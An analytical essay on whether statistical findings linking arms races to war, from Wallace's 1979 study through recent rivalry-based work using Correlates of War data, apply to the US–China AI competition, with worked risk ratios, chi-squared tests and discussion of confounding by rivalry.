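# Applying Correlates of War arms race findings to the US–China AI contest

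## The historical studies and the question put to them

An arms race is a contest in which two states build up their armed forces, each in response to the other. Since 1979 political scientists have tested whether states that arm this way go to war more often than other states. They have mostly used data from the Correlates of War (COW) project, which cover wars, disputes and military strength since 1816. Most later studies found a link, though a much weaker one than the first study reported. The United States and China now compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Several writers argue that arms races have often preceded wars, that the two countries are in an AI race, and that this race therefore raises the risk of war between them.

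The argument also requires that an AI race be enough like a race in battleships or army divisions for the old pattern to apply, a premise people seldom state. Writers who use or resist the argument tend to disagree about different parts of it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a US rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would defeat its own purpose, and they list war among the dangers. To support the claim that arms races can cause conflict, they cite a 2005 statistical study of races between rival states by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison. They then argue by analogy that a state that cannot keep pace may try to disrupt its rival's programme, whether that programme builds missiles or AI.

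Peter Quaranto made a looser version of the case in an essay that the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute published in early 2026. He was responding to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, who in January had announced a strategy to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force. Quaranto warned that a winner-takes-all approach "could increase the risks of future AI-related conflicts". He argues from the technology rather than the record of earlier races, citing, for instance, a study of war games in which AI-supported decision-making leaned towards aggressive escalation. He also allows that AI might help deter a great-power war.

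In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identified three dangers: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of the AI itself. They described the first two as "familiar from past arms races", but thought it far from clear that the US and China were racing yet. They did not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they saw little public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They worried that talk of a race could start one. In November, Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, also asked how real the race was.

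The most guarded treatment came in August from Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They consider whether smaller wars, by serving as testing grounds for AI weapons, might speed up arms racing between the great powers and so make a great-power war more likely. They report that arms races have been most dangerous inside an existing rivalry, and they place the AI competition squarely inside one. They also write that arms races "do not reliably cause war". In their view, the link depends on the rivalry, on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, and on whether each side is responding to the other or both are modernizing in parallel. They call the added risk of great-power war plausible, uncertain and possibly modest.

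One cannot choose between these positions without knowing what the older researchers counted.

### The records behind the studies

Steven Miller, a political scientist who works in this research tradition, sets out two rival views on whether arming brings war in a teaching post from August 2025. One goes back to the Roman maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. On this view, if both sides arm until neither could easily beat the other, war becomes unattractive to both. The other view, which political scientists call the "steps to war" account and associate with John Vasquez, is that arming deepens mistrust, strengthens hardliners at home and closes off peaceful ways to settle a dispute. Both views are coherent but they predict opposite outcomes, so researchers turned to data.

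The data came largely from the Correlates of War Project. According to the project's *History*, the political scientist J. David Singer founded it at the University of Michigan in 1963, and the historian Melvin Small soon joined him. Before they could count wars, they had to define "state" and "war." Hundreds of scholars have since used the definitions in their 1972 book *The Wages of War*. The project has added many other data files, which stop at different dates because different teams maintain them.

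| File | Current release | Years covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Material Capabilities | 7.0 | 1816–2022 | Six yearly indicators of each state's strength |
| Militarized Interstate Disputes | 5.0 | 1816–2014 | Threats, displays and uses of force between states |
| Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes | 4.03 | 1816–2014 | The same kind of dispute, split into pairs of states |
| Inter-State Wars | 4.0 | 1816–2007 | Wars between recognized states |
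| Dyadic Inter-State Wars | (no separate number) | 1816–2010 | Those wars, split into pairs of states |
| Arms Technology | 1.1 | 1816–2023 | Which states had which of 31 kinds of weapon, and when |

A study that relies on the project's dispute file cannot include any dispute after 2014, so nearly all of the present AI contest falls outside the period it can cover.

The capability file is where researchers look for arms buildups. As the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, it gives each state's military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population for every year. The project also combines the six into an index, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). For each indicator $k$ it takes state $i$'s share of the world total in that year, and then it averages the six shares:

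$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

A state with 20% of the world's military spending and 10% of each of the other five totals would score (0.20 + 5 × 0.10) / 6, or about 0.117.

The index is poorly suited to spotting an arms race because it consists of shares. If two rivals double their armies while everyone else does the same, nobody's share changes. Researchers who study arms races therefore go back to the raw figures for spending and personnel and look for unusually fast growth. The project urges the most caution about using the raw figures this way, as a time series, because each indicator has quirks that limit comparison over time.

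One COW data set covers weapons themselves, from percussion-lock muskets to armed drones, according to the Correlates of War Project's *Data Sets* page. Hariri and Wingender (2025) built it and describe it in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*. They included only equipment "explicitly designed to kill", which rules out radar, for example. They recorded whether a state had a weapon in a given year, but not how many it had. The closest entry to AI is the armed drone. An AI system that plans supply routes or finds flaws in an enemy's software would not qualify, however much it strengthened a state.

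### Pairs, disputes and wars

A dyad is a pair of states, and a dyad-year is one pair observed in one year. The United States and China are one dyad, and observing them from 1950 through 2014 gives 65 dyad-years. A world of 200 states has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 dyads, most of which have no dispute to fight over.

A militarized dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* requires that the act be explicitly directed at the other state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. A border clash can qualify, as can an explicit threat to attack that is never carried out. The project grades each dispute by hostility, with use of force at level 4 and war at level 5. Repeated uses of force can together count as a war even if no single incident does.

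Many disputes involve several states, so researchers who study pairs of states have to split these disputes into pairs. The roughly 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001 yield more than 500 pairs that took military action against each other. The split is less precise for earlier disputes, because the project has systematically coded individual incidents only since 1993. For those earlier disputes, a researcher must either find out who confronted whom or assume that every state on one side confronted every state on the other. Under that assumption, a dispute of three states against two becomes six observations, and a world war becomes many more.

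The dispute file also contains plain mistakes. Gibler and Miller (2023) set out to use it, found what they call an overwhelming number of errors, and built a corrected alternative covering the same years, Militarized Interstate Confrontations. A finding about arms races that holds in both files deserves more trust than one that appears in only one.

Escalation means that a dispute becomes a war, and the usual threshold for war is 1,000 battle deaths. The threshold is lower for pairs of states inside a larger war. On its *COW War Data, 1816* page, the Correlates of War Project counts two states as having fought a dyadic war if their forces met in sustained and lethal battles as part of an interstate war, and if each state either lost at least 100 people in those battles or sent at least 1,000 troops into them. Two researchers using different thresholds can therefore agree on the facts but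 disagree about whether a given pair went to war.

The choice of unit matters even more. Studies of disputes measure what share of them escalated, while studies of dyad-years measure how often a pair of states fought in a given year. The second number is far smaller because most pairs do nothing hostile in most years. A rate of escalation per dispute applies to the United States and China only once they are in a dispute, so it is not their chance of war next year.

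### Buildups and races

What researchers can see in the capability file is a mutual military buildup, in which both states of a dyad expand their spending or forces unusually fast at the same time. An arms race is a narrower thing, since each side must be arming because of the other. The equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, an early student of the subject whose theory Miller still regards as the core of how to think about arms races, make the difference exact. If $x$ and $y$ are the armaments of two states, then

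$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms in $a$ and $b$ represent how much the cost of existing arms limits further buying. The terms $g$ and $h$ cover all other motives for arming, such as an old grievance or fear of a third country.

A race requires $k$ and $l$ to be above zero. If both are zero, each state's arms can still grow towards a fixed level, $g/a$ for one state and $h/b$ for the other, if they start below it. An observer who has only the two states' arms levels over time cannot easily tell this case from a race, and most of the datasets contain only those levels.

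Miller cites the recent example of Eritrea and Ethiopia, which went to war in 1998 after a mutual buildup that he thinks arguably began in 1996. The dates are equally consistent with two governments alarmed by each other's purchases and two governments that already expected to fight.

### Carrying a result to a new case

Even if the historical link is real, whether it holds for the United States and China in AI is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for cases, times or conditions other than those studied. Suppose a baker at sea level makes the same cake two hundred times without a failure. A friend in La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, follows the recipe exactly, and the cake collapses because the gas in the batter expands too fast in thin air. The baker's results were sound, but air pressure never varied much in that kitchen, so baking another two hundred cakes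 there would not have shown that pressure mattered.

The US–China AI contest differs from the historical cases in at least three ways. Researchers could count soldiers and military budgets, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. The studies give averages over many pairs of states, while the question here concerns a single pair. And both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which no state had for well over half of the period since 1816.

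Some of these differences could raise the risk of war. Nuclear weapons may make leaders more careful, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the difficulty of counting AI could make war more likely, since two governments that measure the balance differently might each believe they would win.

Miller doubts that the findings transfer. He reran the basic test on newer data for his students and found that buildups and war still go together. He then remarked that "it asks a lot for logics derived from observations of boats", or even of nuclear weapons, to fit the current system. He expects that a modern arms race will not show up simply as spending, manpower or ships. He says this in passing, so it is only a caution. Still, he trained in the steps-to-war school, which expects arming to make war more likely, and he has no obvious reason to play down its findings.

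## Reading what the studies found

The test that Miller reran uses only a four-cell table. A researcher takes a list of militarized disputes, marks which followed a mutual military buildup and which became wars, and counts the disputes in each cell. Suppose 10 of 40 disputes after a buildup became wars, as did 10 of the 100 others. The shares are 25% and 10%, and dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that disputes became wars equally often with or without a buildup.

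Most of the argument since 1979 has been about what goes into the table, including how fast military spending must grow to count as a buildup and whether a war among five states is one case or several. The first published set of choices gave a risk ratio of about 19, and later sets gave about 2 or 3.

### Wallace's index and its critics

The argument began with a paper by Michael Wallace, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, so that a single odd year would not dominate, and took the rate of increase from the curve. For each dispute he then multiplied the two states' rates:

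$$I = r_A \times r_B$$

Wallace wanted high scores only where both states' spending had been growing quickly at the same time. If both grow at 10% a year, the score is 100. If one grows at 20% and the other does not grow, the score is zero, although the two rates add up to the same total.

Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 others (4%). Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning sign and might well play a central role in escalation. He also applied this finding to the debate over SALT II, the arms-control treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating.

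Critics first challenged the index. According to Miller, Wallace never made his measure public, and Paul Diehl, another political scientist, could not replicate it. Multiplying the two states' growth rates also means that a one-sided buildup can score as an unusually fierce race, provided the slower state is growing at all. If one state's spending grows at 30% a year and the other's at 4%, the product is 120, higher than the 100 for two states growing at 10% each.

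The other complaint concerned how Wallace counted the world wars. He entered each pair of states as a separate case, so each world war could count as several wars after several races. He also included pairs that began fighting when a larger war was already under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. An observer could have seen that war between those two was likely without an arms race index.

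Erich Weede argued in 1980 that all disputes and wars with the same set of participants should count as one case. Vasquez (1987) reports in *The Steps to War* that Wallace responded two years later by removing the duplicates that arose when two or more allies entered a war together against a common enemy. That reduced his disputes after an arms race from 28 to 15, of which 11 (73%) became wars. Of the 65 disputes without an arms race, 2 (3%) became wars. The risk ratio rose slightly, from 19 to 24.

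The recount is a good answer to Weede. Splitting the wars had inflated the number of cases, but it had not produced the gap between the two columns. The recount only merged cases, so it doesn't address the complaint about the index. Michael Altfeld took up the question of measurement in 1983, and Wallace replied in the same issue of the journal, but their exchange did not settle it either.

### Diehl's 8% rule

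Diehl's 1983 critique, *Arms Races and Escalation* (also the main title of Wallace's paper), replaced the index with a simple threshold. Both states had to increase their military spending by at least 8% a year for at least three years before the dispute. Growth at 8% a year compounds to about 26% over three years ($1.08^3 \approx 1.26$). Each state has to meet the threshold separately, so the pair growing at 30% and 4% no longer qualifies.

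Diehl applied the rule to serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found no clear link. He still found none when he looked at the nineteenth and twentieth centuries separately, or when he allowed for one-sided buildups.

Diehl's exact figures circulate in two versions. Miller's copy of the table shows 3 wars in 13 disputes after a buildup and 9 in 73 without one. By those counts, 23% of the disputes after a buildup became wars, and 75% of the wars had no buildup before them. Diehl's own abstract gives these shares as 25% and almost 77%. Swapping the rows and columns of Miller's copy gives 3 wars in 12 disputes after a buildup, which is 25%, and 10 of 13 wars without one, which is 76.9%. Both shares now match the abstract, so Miller's copy is almost certainly transposed, and the right comparison is 3 wars in 12 disputes after a buildup against 10 in 74 without one. The difference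 is small, since the risk ratio is about 1.9 either way.

The two percentages in the abstract are also easy to misread because 25% is the share of buildups that were followed by war, while 77% is the share of wars that had no buildup before them. The comparable figure for the 25% is the share of disputes without a buildup that became wars, which is 14% (10 of 74). Of the 86 disputes, 74 (86%) had no buildup before them, so if buildups and war were unrelated, about 86% of the wars should have lacked one too. The actual share is lower, so rather than giving strong evidence that buildups hardly matter, Diehl's table leans slightly in Wallace's direction.

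Vasquez, whose steps-to-war account gives him a stake in the result, objected that Diehl had changed too much at once to conclude that arms races are unrelated to escalation. Diehl dropped ten cases because they belonged to wars already in progress and seven more because they were connected with the world wars. He also added some new disputes and changed the index. For Vasquez, the main lesson was that much of Wallace's finding depended on the world wars and on wars already in progress.

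The counts suggest that this lesson is at best half right. A large part of the disagreement was about what counts as a race. Even if all 17 dropped cases had been wars after a race, the worst possibility for Wallace, 6 of the remaining 11 races would still have ended in war by his coding, about 13 times the rate for other disputes (3 of 71). Dropping cases therefore cannot explain most of the difference between his result and Diehl's. Diehl also had ten wars without a race before them, while Wallace had only three. Dropping cases cannot increase that number, so at least seven of Diehl's wars must either be new to the list or have followed a race by Wallace's index but not by the 8% rule.

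### Sample's attempt to settle it

By the 1990s the two sides were using different measures of arming on different lists of disputes, so neither could refute the other. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested several of these measures on several of the lists.

One measure was Diehl's. Another came from Michael Horn's 1987 dissertation, which set two conditions. A state's military spending had to grow faster in the run-up to a dispute than it did on average from 1816 to 1980, and faster in the second half of the run-up than in the first. The second condition follows Richardson, who thought the dangerous races were the ones that were speeding up. Steady growth of 8% a year meets Diehl's measure but not Horn's. Horn's results varied with the length of the run-up. Over half of the races he measured across twelve years ended in war, but he found no significant link between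 races and war when he used six years.

Sample found a positive and statistically significant link between arms buildups and disputes becoming wars, whichever measure and list she used. One of her tables applies Diehl's index to all the major-power disputes. In that table, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a buildup became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the 204 disputes without one (8%).

To see whether a gap like that could easily be luck, researchers in this debate used the chi-squared test, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. Altogether 31 of the 257 disputes became wars, or about 12%. If buildups and war were unrelated, the 53 disputes after a buildup should have produced about 12% of 53, or 6.4 wars. They produced 14. The same reasoning gives an expected count $E$ for each of the other cells, from its row and column totals:

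$$E = \frac{\text{row total} \times \text{column total}}{257}$$

One then squares the difference between the observed count $O$ and the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the four results.

| Cell | Observed | Expected | $(O-E)^2/E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildup, war | 14 | 6.39 | 9.05 |
| Buildup, no war | 39 | 46.61 | 1.24 |
| No buildup, war | 17 | 24.61 | 2.35 |
| No buildup, no war | 187 | 179.39 | 0.32 |

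The total is 12.97. For a table with two rows and two columns, chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and above 12.97 about three times in ten thousand. Most of the total comes from the first cell, the wars that followed buildups.

The same sum for Diehl's table is 1.06, well below 3.84. But the sum depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the gap. If every count in his table were four times as large, the percentages would be the same, but the sum would be 4.2 and he would have reported a significant link.

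Sample also tested the world war complaint directly by removing the disputed pairs. The link hardly changed, and the small change was not in the direction the critics had assumed. This fits the arithmetic above, in which dropping the world war cases could not account for Diehl's result. Sample's test is the best evidence that the general finding does not come from counting 1914 and 1939 repeatedly. It does not support Wallace's 82%, however, because none of the later tables comes near that figure.

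She then asked what happened after the disputes that had ended peacefully. In many of the disputes that both Wallace and Diehl had coded as arms races without a war, the states were fighting each other within five years. So some apparent successes of peace through strength only postponed war. This lag is harder to interpret than the main result, though, because some disputes without a buildup would also lead to war within five years. Interpreting it requires comparing how quickly the later wars followed disputes with a buildup and disputes without one.

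Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, did not think that the paper, subtitled "Resolving the Debate", had settled the matter. They asked whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, and wanted researchers to include minor powers, which earlier studies had largely left out.

### Miller's reanalysis

Miller's 2025 version does include them. He followed the design of the 2005 study by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, which Katzke and Futerman cite, but used newer data. His cases are "confrontations", the word he and Gibler use for disputes in their corrected file. According to the University of Alabama's *Data User Agreement*, that file follows the COW rules for what counts as a dispute, with some changes. According to the codebook for his data, *mmb_war*, Miller included only confrontations between strategic rivals, which are states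 that see each other as threatening competitors. That leaves 2,324 confrontations, each between two states.

He counted a confrontation as following a buildup only if the buildup had started beforehand and was still going on. He counted it as a war if the lowest estimate of deaths between the two states was at least 1,000. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a buildup, 20 (21%) became wars, compared with 180 of the 2,229 that did not (8%). The chi-squared statistic is 17.9, even with a correction that makes the test more conservative.

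A different dataset, with a different measure of arming and many more states, gives nearly the same two percentages as Sample's table, which is reassuring. But Miller was still adjusting his measure of buildups and asked readers not to use it uncritically.

Weede's old complaint applies here too. Vasquez counts 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, while Miller's file has 200 wars between rivals alone. The 34 years after 1980 cannot account for the difference. Many of the 200 must therefore be parts of the same larger wars. Peaceful cases also come in clusters. The first seven rows of the file are all confrontations between the United States and Cuba, from 1960 to 1986, and none of them followed a mutual buildup. Because they involve the same two governments, they should not be counted as seven independent tests.

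### How large the link is

A risk ratio from a small table is a rough estimate, so it should come with a range. The usual approximation works on the logarithm of the ratio. If $a$ of $n_1$ disputes became wars after a buildup, and $c$ of $n_0$ did without one, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

For Sample's table, this is the square root of 1/14 − 1/53 + 1/17 − 1/204, or 0.326. Multiplying by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives 1.90. Dividing and multiplying the risk ratio of 3.17 by 1.90 gives a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.0. The table below shows the results of the same steps for each study.

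| Study | War after a buildup | War without one | Risk ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 6 to 60 |
| Wallace's 1982 recount | 11 of 15 (73%) | 2 of 65 (3%) | 24 | 6 to 96 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 | 0.6 to 5.8 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.9 |

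Diehl's data are compatible both with no link, since his interval includes 1, and with a ratio of 3.2, which is what Sample found. They therefore don't show that there is no link, although people often cite him for that. Sample's percentages would give about 3.2 wars after a buildup and 6.2 without one in his 86 disputes, and he observed 3 and 10. The number of wars after a buildup, which the debate focused on, almost exactly matches her result. The difference is a few extra wars among disputes with no buildup. A study of this size, with only 12 buildups, would miss an effect as large as Sample's about half the time.

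Diehl's table also doesn't support the opposite view, that arming keeps the peace. His data can't rule out that disputes were about 40% less likely to become wars after a buildup, since the low end of his interval is 0.6. But his best estimate is above 1, and so is every other estimate in the table. As Miller remarks, Wallace's critics mostly showed that he had the size of the link badly wrong, and they did not show that preparing for war prevents it.

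These intervals are too narrow because the formula treats every row as independent evidence. Allowing for the clusters would widen Miller's interval the most. It would reach down to 1 if his 2,324 rows carried only about as much information as 430 independent ones. The table doesn't show the true figure, but a reduction that large is conceivable with so many repeated pairs and divided wars. Disputes after a buildup became wars perhaps two or three times as often as others, though the exact multiple is quite uncertain. These averages also pool two centuries, and the link looks weaker after 1945.

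### From disputes to the risk of war

In the three later tables, between 74% and 79% of the disputes that followed a buildup did not become wars. A government in such a dispute would have had reason for alarm, but even with a ratio of two or three, peace was still more likely than war.

Most wars also came without a mutual buildup. The share was 55% in Sample's table, 77% in Diehl's and 90% in Miller's. Much earlier, Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had overlooked some. One reason, Vasquez suggested, is that many wars are between a strong state and a weak one, and the strong state does not need to race. If he is right, arms races matter mainly in disputes between rough equals, and an average over all wars understates their importance there.

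Buildups are uncommon, so even if they do cause wars, they could account for only a small share of all wars. In Miller's file, 95 confrontations followed a buildup. At the ordinary rate of 8%, about 8 of them would have become wars, but 20 did. So at most about 12 of the 200 wars, or 6%, could be blamed on buildups. In Sample's table, where buildups are more common, the same calculation gives about 10 of 31. Someone trying to explain why wars happen in general might reasonably look at other causes first. For two states that are already arming, this share matters less than how much more often confrontations become wars after a buildup.

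To turn a rate per dispute into a yearly chance of war, one has to multiply it by the chance that a dispute occurs:

$$P(\text{war}) = P(\text{dispute}) \times P(\text{war} \mid \text{dispute})$$

Suppose two states have a hypothetical 20% chance of a dispute each year, and never more than one dispute a year. Using Sample's percentages, their yearly chance of war is about 1.7% without a buildup (0.20 × 8.3%). With a buildup, it is about 5.3% (0.20 × 26.4%), if arming leaves the number of disputes unchanged.

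The yearly chance of a dispute may not stay at 20% during a buildup. Two heavily armed states might become more careful and avoid confrontations that they would once have risked. If the buildup cut the chance of a dispute to 6.3%, the yearly chance of war would be back at 1.7%, but the ratio of 3.2 among disputes would not change. Deterrence could be preventing many disputes, and the tables would include only the ones it failed to prevent. Arming could also provoke more disputes, through patrols, tests and threats, and then the tables would understate the danger. No study that starts from a list of disputes can distinguish between these possibilities.

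## Deciding whether arms races cause war or accompany it

Two states may arm and then fight because arming pushed them towards war, or because an old quarrel led them to do both. The dispute data look the same either way, but the two explanations have different implications for a new case. If rivalry causes both arms races and wars, the historical pattern will hold for the United States and China only to the extent that their rivalry resembles the earlier ones, and their AI programmes may add nothing to the danger of war.

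If arming itself raises the risk of war, an agreement to slow the AI contest could lower it. If the rivalry alone raises the risk, such an agreement would not change it, although a race would still be a useful warning sign.

### Three readings of the same table

Crescenzi and Diehl wanted researchers to find out which of three relationships explains the correlation between arms races and war. If the link is direct, arming by itself makes war more likely. If it is indirect, arming works through something else, for example by producing more disputes, any of which might escalate to war. If it is spurious, a third factor, most plausibly rivalry, causes both arms races and wars. To tell the first two from the third, researchers would have to know what would have happened if the same two states, with the same quarrel, had not armed.

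The 1930s show how hard it is to tell whether an arms race causes a war or only accompanies it. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler hoped to gain military supremacy first and then launch wars of expansion. That plan could explain both German rearmament and the war. But Britain and France rearmed in 1935–36 in response to Germany, so this was also an arms race in the strict sense.

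A made-up example shows how large a spurious link can be. Suppose a dataset has 11,000 dyad-years, 1,000 of them from rival pairs. Rivals spend half their years in a mutual buildup, and war occurs in 5% of their years, whether they are arming or not. Other pairs spend a tenth of their years in a buildup, and war occurs in 0.1% of their years, again regardless of arming.

| Pairs | Years with a buildup | Wars in those years | Years without one | Wars in those years |
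|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 500 | 25 | 500 | 25 |
| Others | 1,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 9 |
| All | 1,500 | 26 (1.7%) | 9,500 | 34 (0.4%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that buildups make war almost five times as likely, although in this example they have no effect. Comparing rivals only with other rivals avoids this mistake. Miller's table of strategic rivals already makes that comparison, and the gap remains. The presence of rivalry alone therefore can't explain his result, but its intensity still could if rivals both arm more and fight more in their worst years.

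Some evidence supports half of the joint-product reading. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, Salient Stakes, and the Causes of Conventional Arms Races*, found that arms races are most likely where states compete over something that matters a great deal to them. Such competition could plausibly lead to war without any arming. But this finding shows only that the suspected common cause produces arms races, and leaves open whether the arming then adds to the risk of war.

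In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser judges whether a buildup is to blame for a war by asking whether arming was the state's best available way to protect itself. If it was, the state's dangerous surroundings deserve much of the blame for both the buildup and any war it provokes. This test is useful to a government deciding what to do, but it doesn't settle whether buildups cause war, because a buildup that a government had good reason to choose can still make war more likely.

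### Counting the disputes that never happened

A list of disputes leaves out all the cases where arming kept the peace. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They looked at strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, including their peaceful years. If two rivals raced for a decade without a dispute, that counted as evidence for deterrence.

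*Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, a data file in the conflict research software package peacesciencer, covers 71 arms races over almost two centuries. Its documentation lists the two states in each race and the years in which it began and ended. That is a modest number for such a long period, but it is large enough to make the races that stayed peaceful visible.

The choice of strategic rivals matters here because it lets researchers study why disputes start without making disputes part of the definition of a rival. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, in their work on Greece and Turkey, describe two main ways of identifying rivals. Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl relied largely on behaviour, including how often two states had disputes. Other researchers can repeat their procedure, but it cannot help explain why disputes start, because it already uses disputes to identify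 rivals. The strategic rivalry approach relies on scholars' judgments about whether leaders saw each other as enemies, which are harder to reproduce.

Gibler and colleagues found that arms races made both disputes and war more likely. This is evidence against the idea that arming prevents enough disputes to offset the greater danger of those that still occur. Arming may have had that effect in particular pairs of rivals, but this was not the usual pattern.

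They then used a selection model, which treats the start of a dispute and its passage into war as two linked steps. In its usual form, the model has two equations:

$$D^* = \alpha A + \beta X + u, \qquad W^* = \gamma A + \delta Z + v$$

Here $A$ indicates whether the two states are in an arms race, $X$ and $Z$ are other measured conditions, and $u$ and $v$ represent all unmeasured factors. A dispute occurs when $D^*$ is above zero. It becomes a war when $W^*$ is also above zero, but researchers can observe this second step only for pairs that had a dispute. The model estimates the effect of the arms race at each step and the correlation between $u$ and $v$.

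Suppose that arming deters all but the most determined governments from entering disputes. The disputes that still occur during an arms race will then involve unusually determined governments, and more of those disputes will become wars even if weapons have no effect on escalation. Datasets rarely measure factors such as determination, so an ordinary table would make the arms race look like the cause. A selection model is meant to separate the effect of the arms race from the effect of determination.

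The associations with disputes and with war both survived. This is stronger evidence than the dispute tables could give, especially against the claim that arming usually deters. But the model takes $A$ as given. It can account for hidden determination that carries a pair from dispute to war, but not for a hidden plan to attack that led a government to arm in the first place. These estimates also depend on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. They are most reliable when some condition affects whether disputes start but not how they end, and such conditions are hard to find.

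### Britain, Benin and the stages of a rivalry

Rider and Diehl returned to the question with Michael Findley in *Just Part of the Game?* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2011), which examines how rivalry changes the relationship between arming and war across 54,244 dyad-years. They counted 554 onsets of a mutual military buildup, of which only 63, or 11%, fell in years of rivalry. The other 491 included implausible pairs such as the United Kingdom and Benin, a small West African state. Britain does not set its defence budget in response to what Benin buys.

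Such matches arise easily because a few states arming at once make many pairs. If $n$ states all raise their military spending quickly in the same years, a rule that looks only for simultaneous growth finds up to

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

buildups. Ten states make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Nioutsikos and colleagues add that coincidences are especially likely when military spending is rising around the world, or when states have several enemies. In those cases each government may be reacting to someone, just not to the other member of the pair.

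When rivalry causes both a buildup and a war, it makes buildups look more dangerous than they are. Counting coincidental buildups as arms races has the opposite effect, because it adds pairs such as Britain and Benin that were never going to fight. If 6% of the 63 buildups between rivals led to war and none of the other 491 did, the rate for all 554 would be only 0.7%. A study of all pairs can contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

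The results depended on the stage of the rivalry. In mature rivalries, those with at least six previous militarized disputes, the yearly probability of war was 1.44% without a recent arms race and 6.21% with one, about 4.3 times as high. Early in a rivalry, the probability of war was no higher with an arms race.

The lack of an effect early in a rivalry counts against the idea that weapons push states towards war whatever their relationship. The increase from 0.0144 to 0.0621 in mature rivalries is hard to explain by rivalry alone, since both figures come from pairs with a long record of hostility. But relations between two states with six past disputes can still improve or worsen from one decade to the next. If the states arm when relations are worst, those poor relations account for some of the increase. The figures also rest on few cases, because the 63 onsets are spread across every stage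 of rivalry.

Rivalries are themselves a selected group, which can change findings about what leads to war. *War and Rivalry among Great Powers* (Lemke and Reed, 2001) used six conditions to estimate the chance of becoming rivals and the chance of war together, and found that the two processes were linked. Great powers that shared a border or were about equal in strength were less likely to fight as rivals, once the model allowed for the effect of those conditions on becoming rivals. Rider, Findley and Diehl followed the same approach. This work supports a narrower claim than the old one about arms races in general, which is that arms races add to the danger of war within a rivalry, mainly in its later stages. Nioutsikos and colleagues say this line of research gives arms races a "secondary but still important" role.

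However, comparing pairs of states at the same stage of rivalry may miss an indirect effect of arming. Gibler and colleagues found that arms races lead to more disputes, and disputes make a rivalry mature. An early arms race could therefore help move two states into the stage where a later race is dangerous.

Nioutsikos and colleagues suggest that a military buildup by Greece and the Ottoman Empire after a dispute in 1854 may have helped turn a mild rivalry into the severe one that they date from 1866. They are less sure that arming did much harm after that. From 1866 to 1924 the two states had 14 disputes, three of which became wars, but by the main spending measure there was only one mutual buildup, in 1910–13. One war began during it and another crisis followed soon after. They suspect that governments in a severe rivalry get used to high military spending and are less alarmed by it. That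 would make arming less dangerous in a severe rivalry, roughly the reverse of what Rider, Findley and Diehl found.

One pair of states can't overturn a comparison of many, and this evidence depends heavily on how buildups are measured. Between 40% and 57% of the disputes from 1866 to 1924 began during mutual buildups if any generally rising spending on both sides counts, rather than only growth above the average for the period. The calmer years from 1930 to 1956 are more informative, because Greece and Turkey went through mutual buildups without any disputes between them. The Greece–Turkey study attributes those buildups to the wider European crisis and then the early Cold War. Buildups without an underlying quarrel led to no disputes here, as one would expect from both the rivalry reading and the study of mature rivalries.

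### Spending and conflict since 1948

Economists have recently come at the question from the side of deterrence. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, combined data on military spending with all armed conflicts since 1948, for 161 countries. Their main outcome was whether a country was involved in a conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle that year. For country $i$ in year $t$, they estimated

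$$\text{Conflict}_{i,t} = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \gamma \log(\text{Spending}_{i,t}) + \beta\,\text{Conflict}_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

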